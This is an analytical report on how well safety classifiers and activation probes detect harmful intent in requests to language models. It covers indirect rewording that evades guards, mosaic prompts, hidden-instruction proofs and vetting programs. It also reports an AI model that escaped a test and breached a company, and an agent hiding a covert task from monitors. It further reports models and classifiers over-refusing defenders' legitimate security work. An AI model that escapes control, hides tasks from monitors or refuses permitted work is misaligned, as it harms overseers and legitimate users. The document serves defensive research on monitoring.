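Seven monitors scored the same requests: four guard models, two activation probes on Gemma, and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on the WildChat prompts and used that threshold for all three levels.

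| Monitor | Indirect versions flagged | Direct versions flagged | Blunt versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% |

Every monitor flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. gpt-oss-safeguard, the model that reasons over a written policy, changed least, but its scores cluster so close to 1 that numerical noise determines some of its verdicts. Karne therefore took a majority vote over three runs.

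Length may explain part of the pattern. The median length was 46 tokens for the indirect versions, 20 for the direct ones and 32 for the blunt ones. Most of the increase in flags came between the indirect and direct levels, where the requests also became much shorter. But all seven monitors flagged more of the blunt versions than the direct ones, even though the blunt versions were longer, so length can't be the whole explanation.

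### Recall on requests the model would answer

Ordinary recall is misleading here because Gemma's refusals and the monitors' flags rose together. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the 647 direct versions, but Gemma would have refused 576 of the 647 anyway. Of the 71 requests Gemma would have answered, Llama Guard 3 flagged about 25 (35%).

*Answered-request recall* counts only the harmful requests that the target model would answer:

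answered-request recall = (answered harmful requests that the monitor flags) / (all answered harmful requests)

Karne defends this measure by arguing that a guard adds nothing when it blocks a request the target model would refuse anyway. This is true if the guard's purpose is to keep harmful answers from users, but an operator that reviews accounts with many flags may still learn something from a flag on a refused request.

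The next table gives recall on the indirect versions, split by how Gemma responded to them. Gemma refused 344 requests in all eight samples when they were blunt but answered them at a softer level. The last column counts how many of these reached Gemma unflagged in a version it would answer.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Answered-request recall | Missed out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
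| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Each guard model missed between 153 and 321 of the 344 requests (44% to 93%). The probes and Latent Guard did worse than every guard model except Llama Guard 3, and combining monitors caught few of the missed requests.

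The attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 22% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. AUROC can hide this weakness because it barely reflects performance at false positive rates as low as 1%. It was also calculated over all 647 requests, and the ones Gemma would refuse anyway raise the figure.

An operator could catch more of these requests by lowering the threshold. At a 10% false positive rate, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344 requests, though Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Very few operators could accept wrongly flagging 10% of harmless requests to an ordinary chatbot.

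The results also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the thresholds. When Karne used a different collection of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same 1% limit required stricter thresholds, and Qwen3Guard's misses rose from 245 to 330.

A guard's answered-request recall also depends on the target model. Qwen3-32B, a second target model, answered 482 of the indirect versions and 27 of the blunt ones. It answered 470 requests only when they were worded indirectly, and the best guard missed 195 of these.

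### Whether a softer request is a milder one

A sceptic could say that users who word a request indirectly are asking for less, so Gemma is right to answer and the guards are right to let the request through.

Karne replied by grading each answer against the original request instead of the softened version that Gemma had received. Two automatic graders, working independently, both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people also graded 200 of the answers, without knowing that Gemma might have seen different wording. One judged that all 198 answers they rated fulfilled the original request in a usable form, and the other judged that 194 of 200 did. So Gemma was mostly giving the same help it had refused when asked bluntly.

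This is a good reply about the answers, but it doesn't settle whether wording is evidence of a user's intent. Karne held intent fixed by making each version ask for the same help, and no users took part. In real traffic, people who ask softly may be more innocent on average than people who ask bluntly, so a classifier that gives them a lower score could be making a reasonable inference. But anyone can get the lower score by rewording, and the answer is just as dangerous if the user means harm.

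Severity could also confound the comparison between answered and refused requests, because at any one level these are different requests. Gemma may answer the milder ones while the guards flag the more serious ones. Karne checked this by splitting the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards pooled, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Differences between categories are therefore an unlikely explanation, though severity could still vary within a category.

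### What changes inside the models

To test whether a monitor that reads activations can detect harmful intent without being misled by wording, Karne measured a *harm reading* inside Gemma. The reading is how far a new request's activations lie along the direction from the average for 100 harmless prompts to the average for 100 harmful ones. Its unit is the standard deviation (SD) of the reading across ordinary harmless prompts.

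The average reading was +1.2 SD for indirect requests that Gemma answered, +3.1 SD for indirect requests it refused, and +4.9 SD for blunt requests it refused. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt and answered when softer, the reading was 3.8 SD lower on average in the softer version. Latent Guard uses the same reading, and its 1% threshold was +2.1 SD, so softer wording often took a request below the threshold. In Qwen3Guard, the reading for the same 344 requests also fell, by 2.1 SD.

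These measurements show that the reading and the wording change together, but not that bluntness causes the guard's verdict. Karne therefore changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly and left the text alone, a technique called steering. Half of the requests supplied the average change in activations from the indirect to the blunt version. Karne then added that change to the activations for indirect requests from the other half, using only requests that Gemma would answer. At each of eight layers, the new activations were

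h′ = h + α · s · e

where h is the original activation, e is the direction of the average change, s is its average size and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the request moves as far as an average request does when someone rewrites it from indirect to blunt.

| Strength α | Explicitness shift | Same shift without the harm direction | Shift learned from harmless requests | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
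| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

A full shift raised the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100% without any change to the text. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect.

Karne also computed a shift from 450 harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels, and it still raised the flag rate to 96%. With the harm direction removed, this shift barely changed the harm reading but still raised the flag rate to 85%. Bluntness therefore seems to affect the verdict through more than the harm direction Karne measured.

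Karne steered only one guard, with one kind of intervention, and presents the result as consistent with the other evidence, not as proof. Subtracting one average direction can't rule out that information about harm remains elsewhere in the activations. All the requests were single messages in English, so the experiment provides little evidence about long conversations, where intent can emerge gradually. The results for blunt wording come from only 12 answered requests. Another 29 requests, mostly about biology, were excluded because the rewriting model refused them, so the set has few requests on a subject that greatly worries developers.

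*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested internal monitors on 15 open models, using 2,248 requests reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless or harmless ones looked harmful. The monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data, but on the reworded requests the median AUROC of one of them, Latent Guard, was 0.62. A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs reached 0.75 on the reworded requests and beat Latent Guard on all 15 models.

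Mishra and colleagues also found that the result depends on where a monitor reads the activations. The figures above are from readings at the end of the user's request. A reading just before the model replies caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false positive rate. But that reading closely matched each model's decision to refuse, so it is a weak check on a model that has decided to answer.

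Some of the extra catches weren't real gains either. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. When they audited 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Karne's counts are less prone to this error because a language model read each reply. Where the human checkers disagreed with the model, they mostly thought it had counted too few answers.

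Activations contain some information that the text classifiers missed. With 2,000 training examples per class, a linear probe scored 0.11 higher in AUROC on persuasively worded harmful requests than a text classifier trained on the same examples. But access to activations doesn't solve the problem by itself, since Karne's two probes were trained on 3,000 prompts in all and still missed most of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

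### Other tests of paraphrase

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 15 models, 13 of them dedicated guards, on 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. They wrote indirect versions of the unsafe prompts by hand because they had found that automatic methods often changed the meaning.

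On average, the share of unsafe prompts that the 15 models missed rose from about 7% to 30%. For Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of guard-model downloads at the time, it rose from 1% to 32%. The same model missed 85% of indirect requests in Karne's experiment, but the two results are not directly comparable because Karne used different prompts and a threshold that allowed few false alarms.

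IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed only 3% to 9% of the indirect prompts. Some of that success may come from a tendency to flag any unusual text. One model flagged 3% of the safe prompts as written, but at least 40% when typing errors were added. Bassani and Sanchez did not test indirect versions of the safe prompts, which would have shown whether the Granite models were detecting harm or just flagging indirect phrasing. They also warn that 100 prompts can reveal weaknesses but can't establish that a model is robust.

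Small changes in phrasing can also affect guards that judge answers. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) compares two polite refusals. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The word "unsafe" may well have lowered the second score.

Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase a set of answers, then counted how often at least one paraphrase changed a guard model's verdict. Across the six guard models they tested, the verdict changed for fewer than 1% of answers confidently classified as safe, but for 36% to 75% of those confidently classified as unsafe, depending on the model. Paraphrasing can remove the words that marked a harmful answer as unsafe, but it is unlikely to add such words to an ordinary harmless answer.

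These rates probably overstate the problem. Testing more paraphrases gives a verdict more chances to change, and some paraphrases may not have meant the same thing as the original. A small language model checked them for this. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the human-rated similarity threshold that Pinneri and Louizos had chosen, though a stricter setting did better. They later trained guards to score paraphrases more consistently.

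Paraphrasing a request rarely changes some guards' verdicts. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as sending an email or making a payment. They reworded the user's request in six ways in English and left everything else, including the action, unchanged. For general-purpose models acting as guards, rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a meaningless change in spacing did. For the four purpose-built agent guards, the average difference was between 1.3 and 3.5 points.

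This is consistent with Karne because the rewording wasn't meant to hide an aim and the guards had access to the proposed action. None of the 3,660 verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the strongest guards, changed when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request. A guard that can judge the action has much less need to infer intent from tone.

Translation had a larger effect. ShieldAgent, one of the purpose-built guards, changed 12% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average change after subtracting the effect of spacing rose from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. The English-only experiments may therefore understate how much the form of a request can affect a verdict.

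## When the words of a request cannot settle its purpose

Better training can help a classifier that mistakes blunt wording for harmful intent, because a more careful reader could tell from the request what the user is asking for. But some requests don't reveal the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a scheme for vetted security workers, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code." The code's owner may want a list of weaknesses to repair, but someone planning to break into a system that runs the code wants the same list and can type the same words.

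### Identical words, different aims

A text classifier computes its score from the text alone, so identical texts get identical scores. Suppose 1,000 people send that sentence, 950 to fix their own code and 50 to attack someone else's. Flagging it stops all 50 attackers but also the 950 people fixing their code, while allowing it lets everyone through. Flagging it at random half the time stops about half of each group. Recall on this sentence therefore equals the false positive rate, and neither more training data nor a larger model can change that.

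In real traffic, attackers' requests and honest users' requests overlap only partly. Let A(x) be the share of attackers' requests that have the exact text x, and H(x) the same share for honest users. The overlap is the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of A(x) and H(x). No classifier's recall can exceed its false positive rate by more than 1 minus the overlap. If the overlap is 0.9, a classifier limited to a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of attackers' requests.

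The guard models in Karne's experiment missed information that was in the text, since human reviewers could see that the indirect and blunt versions asked for the same thing. But a human reviewer couldn't determine the purpose of "find vulnerabilities in my code" any better than a classifier could. Developers can roughly test which problem they have by asking experts to judge a user's purpose from the text alone. If the experts agree and turn out to be right, the classifier is failing to use information in the text, and better examples should help. If the experts are guessing, the labels in the training data are guesses too.

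A blocked user usually can't tell whether the classifier misread the request or whether attackers ask for the same thing. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer takes an action such as saving a change. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request, and either explanation is possible.

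The wording of benign and malicious requests overlaps most when the requests are dual-use, which OpenAI finds especially common in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches a model to give as much help as is safe regardless of who is asking, which avoids some of the guessing about intent. But an operator who wants to give defenders the full answer still has to work out which users are defenders.

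### What a stated purpose is worth

Users often add a reason, such as having the owner's permission to test a system. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which this should change an estimate of their intent:

odds of an attacker after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of attackers who make a given statement divided by the share of honest users who make it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dual-use requests come from attackers, so each request has a 5% chance of coming from an attacker before anyone reads the reasons given. Suppose also that 60% of the honest users say they have permission.

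| Attackers who claim permission | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attacker, given the claim | Chance of an attacker, given no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| 60% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 7.3% | 1.3% |

If attackers rarely claim permission, the claim is good evidence of innocence. Once they claim it as often as honest users do, the ratio is 1 and the claim should not change the estimate. A classifier trained on data from the first row would still cut its estimate to 0.5%, even though the true figure would be back at 5%.

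Attackers have a strong incentive to make the claim as often as honest users do, because it takes only a few words. They could even make it more often, since some honest users don't explain themselves. A classifier updated on current data would then treat the claim as slightly suspicious, and attackers would do better to drop it. Attackers stop gaining from such changes only when the ratio is 1, meaning that both groups make the claim equally often.

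A request's wording is better evidence of its purpose when the user admits malicious intent. Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" even for the security professionals it has vetted. This makes sense because honest users seldom claim a criminal purpose, and claiming one gets the request refused. However, the rule only applies to users who admit their intent.

A claim of innocence is informative when someone can check it or when making it deters attackers more than legitimate users. A fee that both groups would willingly pay doesn't help tell them apart. When organisations apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI makes their answers and attestations part of the contract. A false answer could put an established company in breach, but a criminal applying through a shell company has much less to lose.

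A check works better if it is hard to fake. Suppose 5% of users making a request are attackers, and the operator asks for proof of permission that 95% of honest users but only 10% of attackers can supply. The likelihood ratio for those who pass is about 0.105, so the proof, which is separate from the wording of the request, lowers the chance that a user is an attacker from 5% to about 0.6%.

### Harmful aims spread over several requests

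A series of requests might reveal a user's purpose even when each request alone reveals almost nothing. Someone can divide a harmful project into parts that are each useful for ordinary work and ask for them one at a time. A filter that judges each request separately misses the harm, because it comes from how the user combines the parts.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls these mosaic prompts. Its main example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Individual functions in ransomware can be benign, and a filter that blocked them all would also block a lot of normal programming. If the user asks for each part in a new conversation, the filter cannot compare it with the others.

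Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that splitting up a project works only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how they fit together. For example, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet can in principle supply any forbidden text, but only to someone who already knows the text. Splitting is therefore most useful to people who understand the overall plan but lack some of the skills to carry it out.

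Bayes' rule shows how much an operator gains by looking at the requests together. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a harmful project with seven parts, and requests for each part are 1.5 times as common among such users as among everyone else. Any one request raises the chance that the user has the harmful project from 0.1% to 0.15%, which doesn't justify blocking anything. If the requests are independent given the user's aim, all seven together multiply the odds by about 17, which raises the chance to 1.7% and might justify a closer look. If each request were three times as common among harmful users, the chance after all seven would be 69%.

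Assuming that the requests are independent is generous, because legitimate projects also have related parts. A penetration tester may ask for all seven in the same order, and the history can then be as ambiguous as each request in it.

### Monitoring the whole conversation

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much a monitor gains from reading the whole conversation. They used an existing collection of harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests, with a median of seven. An open model, Gemma 4, played the agent and also made up the results of its tool calls. In some conversations, they mixed unrelated harmless requests in with the harmful ones.

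Each monitor gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10 as the conversation went on. Pramod and colleagues allowed it to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, and then measured its recall on the harmful ones. They also checked whether the first flag came in time. For this they defined a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. These are the results with Gemma as the monitor:

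| What the monitor read | What it judged | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
| The conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| The conversation so far | The purpose of the tasks taken together | 96% | 17% |
| Quotations that another model call had picked out | The quotations | 93% | 50% |

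The top two rows give the cleanest comparison because the monitor judges the same thing with and without the history. Adding the history cut the share of conversations it missed from 22% to 6%.

The monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks had the highest recall but the worst timing of the four, because it usually flagged too early. Pramod and colleagues found that early flags often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one of the 21 cases they inspected, nothing harmful had come up. When they allowed monitors to be up to four messages early, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. Part of the timing problem therefore comes from how strictly good timing is defined, and an operator who wants to stop a break-in would probably accept a flag that came a few messages early.

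For each harmful conversation, Pramod and colleagues built versions in which the agent refuses to continue. Most of the models they tried as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations that ended in a refusal at the first harmful step. They count these flags as false positives, since the agent did nothing wrong. For a system meant to judge the user, the flags look more like correct answers, because the user wanted the same thing whether or not the agent refused.

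Giving a monitor more history isn't always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which an AI agent spread a covert task over several separate code changes. Monitors that were just shown more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

These monitors may also perform worse in practice. The 10% limit on false positives is again too loose for a public chatbot. One model wrote all the agents' messages, and language models labelled where the harm begins. Pramod and colleagues add that good scores on the benchmark are not evidence of robustness to an adversary who knows about the monitor and plans around it.

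The benchmark also covers only single conversations, so it has no results for aims spread over several conversations or accounts. To track those aims, a company has to store conversations and link them to a person. A user can break that link by opening another account or taking some of the requests to a different company's model. Gathering more evidence of users' intent also means keeping more data about people who have done nothing wrong.

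### What the impossibility results prove

Several theoretical papers argue that no filter can work reliably, however well it is trained. Their theorems are sound but rest on assumptions that deployed filters only partly meet.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues treat a filter as a function that passes permitted texts unchanged and replaces all others with something permitted, such as a refusal. Their first argument applies Rice's theorem to requests or answers that contain computer programs. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Whether a program is malware depends on its behaviour, and only some programs are malware, so no filter can recognise all malware without mistakes.

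Rice's theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also rules out only methods that are right about every program. Antivirus software is subject to the same limit and still catches a lot of malware. The theorem has little relevance to the typical chatbot request, which contains no program.

Their second argument does allow for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer when the user asks, such as encrypting it, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. A forbidden text should stay forbidden after encryption, since the user can decrypt it. The proof then works by contradiction:

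1. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others.
2. Pick one of each. Some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted one.
3. The permitted text could therefore be the forbidden one in disguise, so the filter has to forbid it too.

A consistent filter must therefore permit everything or forbid everything. This standard of consistency is strict, because the filter has to reject any text that might be a disguise, however unlikely. A real filter can use probabilities and classify an ordinary paragraph about gardening as harmless. The proof also covers only filters that check the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues say that it doesn't extend to systems that consider requests and answers together, and that they left out methods that read a model's internal activations.

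Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, look at what a user can infer from permitted answers. They measure how far the answers raise an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

leakage = (confidence after) × log(confidence after / confidence before)

If the attacker starts by guessing evenly among four options and ends up 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15. Because the formula multiplies by the final confidence, a rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, after which the attacker still knows almost nothing.

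Glukhov and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to filter a model's inputs and outputs in an experiment with biology and chemistry questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. An automated attacker that asked only related questions gained more information on average than one that tried to jailbreak the model. It also triggered the filter less often, averaging at most 0.34 flags per attempt, even though an attempt typically took six exchanges.

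They then consider what it would take to guarantee safety with a filter that limits the average leak from each conversation to ε. Over k separate conversations, the expected total is at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another, which is zero if they are independent given what the attacker already believes. To cap the total, a developer has to divide the allowance among all the questions an attacker might ask.

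Glukhov and colleagues design a filter that limits how much information leaks to an attacker by sometimes returning nothing. It passes each of the model's answers with a probability equal to the leakage allowance per answer divided by the most that one answer could leak, capped at 1. If the worst answer leaks 1 unit and an attacker can ask ten questions under a total allowance of 0.5, the allowance per answer is 0.05. The filter then withholds 95% of answers from everyone it applies to, and the model loses 95% of its usefulness to them. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that under any filter that guarantees such a limit, an honest user can learn less the more closely their question matches the attacker's.

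That is the dual-use problem stated mathematically, and it is the most relevant of these results for intent classifiers. But it applies to guarantees, and a filter can still make an attack slower or more likely to fail without capping what the most capable attacker might learn. The calculation also requires a developer to specify what attackers already believe, which nobody knows in practice. It assumes the filter keeps no record of earlier conversations, which account-level monitoring is meant to change.

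Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, derive a limit based on computing time. They assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, that harmless prompts are varied, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and extra processors don't speed it up. The standard puzzle is to compute r raised to the power 2^t, modulo n, where n is the product of two large primes. This requires squaring a number t times in a row, unless the solver knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

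Ball and colleagues use a time-lock puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in a prompt. A language model that writes an innocent prompt makes many random choices between words. In the proof, the encrypted instruction replaces that randomness, and the puzzle's solution is the key. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The target model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the instruction, but the word choices look random to the faster filter. A fast filter that could tell such prompts from innocent ones could also break the puzzle.

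The argument works only if the target model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues build such a model for the proof and admit that its behaviour is contrived, but they argue that flaws which once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants a guarantee for every possible model. But the theorem shows only that some models defeat all fast filters, and gives no reason to think that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them.

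Further theorems in the paper remove the speed limit on the filter but assume even more cooperation from the model, which either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use. In another theorem, which covers filters on answers, Ball and colleagues choose both the model and the definition of harm, so that an answer counts as harmful because of what it conceals.

They conclude that no filter outside the model can guarantee safety, and that judgement has to come from within it. Activation probes read the model from within, so the proof doesn't cover them, but Karne's results show that this alone doesn't make them reliable.

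A filter with enough time could recover the hidden instructions in this proof, which are in the text, but no amount of time would reveal the user's purpose in a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code", because the text doesn't contain it.

### Evidence from outside the text

*LLM Censorship*, by Glukhov and colleagues, recommends that developers treat filtering as a security problem and use security tools such as access controls and user monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI have since done this for cybersecurity by checking users' identities in advance and relaxing some safeguards for those who pass. By April 2026, OpenAI was extending its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

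Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. OpenAI's Trusted Access, now part of a product line called Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
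| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to specialised cyber models |

For the lowest tier, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of their work. A company that wants Red Team Access must attest to background checks and tightly controlled devices, and show that it does this work. A small testing firm needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews top-tier applications with the US government.

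Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's checks for individuals include a government ID and the "know your customer" procedures used in banking. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key for signing in.

Passing the checks doesn't always get a user much more help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as requests for exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removed the separate classifiers but kept the model's own refusal training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only through Red, completed 95.0%. So for the most sensitive work, an operator has to offer verified users a different model as well as a more lenient filter.

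OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue users, and individuals can't apply for Red. An independent researcher therefore normally has no way to get fewer refusals on those models, though OpenAI has made some exceptions.

### Delay and privacy

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Some see verification as part of the problem. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in their own product, but Anthropic's safeguards then stopped it from fixing the flaw. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over a passport or ID card, and giving up any exemption from data retention. They fixed the flaw with an open-weight model instead.

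The complaint about data is partly out of date or overstated. Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. The complaint about the passport is harder to answer. Anthropic tells users that they don't need verification to review code or patch known issues, which is roughly what this engineer was doing. If the classifier blocks such work anyway, people have to prove their identity to make up for its mistakes.

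Delay matters most in an emergency. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, describes a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, the model refused, and switching to an open-weight one took time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but Red Team decisions were taking longer in October 2026 because of high demand. Verification therefore helps with an incident only if the defender applied well before it.

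Approval can also fail for reasons unrelated to intent. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. The programme isn't available in every region, and some verified users once lost access because of a technical error on OpenAI's side and had to reapply. Both companies warn that approved users will still have some requests blocked.

Bianco and the engineer both point out that criminals avoid these restrictions by using open-weight models that don't refuse. The further those models lag behind the restricted ones, the less this weakens the case for verification. Bianco thinks they have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, restrictions do little to stop attackers and considerably hinder defenders. But if a restricted model is clearly better at finding vulnerabilities, it is still worth keeping from attackers, even for a few months.

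### Identity as a proxy for intent

A passport check establishes who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they want. It is better evidence than tone or a stated purpose, because a false identity, a certification or a year-old business is much harder to obtain than a polite sentence is to write. Verified users also have more to lose, since the company knows whom to report. Malicious users should therefore be much less likely than legitimate users to pass verification, giving a likelihood ratio well below 1, though neither company has published the figures needed to calculate it.

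Making access depend on identity also makes identities worth stealing, which is presumably why Anthropic and OpenAI both require so much account security. Anthropic requires members to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days, and OpenAI suspends individuals who no longer have a registered hardware key. These measures help ensure that the person using an account is its owner, but they don't show what that person intends to do.

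Identity checks also work badly for honest people who lack formal credentials. A self-taught researcher with no employer can be as trustworthy as a certified tester at a large firm, but can't get the same access. The certified tester could have a grudge or a second job. OpenAI forbids verified users from doing dual-use work with malicious intent or beyond what a system's owner has authorised. But a tester with permission to attack one server can move on to another without authorisation, sending the same requests from the same approved account.

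## The dispute over Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers in June 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, ordinary users could not get looser cybersecurity safeguards by proving who they were. Its classifiers had to tell attackers from defenders mainly by what they typed and what the model was about to answer. Three days later, after learning of a way past those classifiers, the US government barred Anthropic from offering the model to foreigners, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. The ensuing dispute concerned both how serious the bypass was and what the classifiers were supposed to detect.

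### What the classifiers were meant to block

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so a great deal depended on Fable's classifiers.

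In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5's classifiers as separate AI systems that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked many requests it thought were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It works like a low threshold for blocking. Anthropic also expects the margin to limit the harm from jailbreaks, because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches help that was probably harmless anyway, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous.

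After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
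| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, incident response | Allow, and treat any block as a likely error |

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who does it and with whose permission. Fable couldn't check either, so it was meant to block the whole category. For these tasks, then, the company had largely given up on judging intent and judged the type of task instead.

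Vulnerability finding appears in both dual-use rows. Which row applies depends on how hard the flaw is to find and on what other companies' models can do at the time. Neither fact is in the user's request, and nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it. The classifiers also check Fable's output, but even a finished description of a flaw doesn't show whether another company's model would have found it.

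### From the bypass to the model's return

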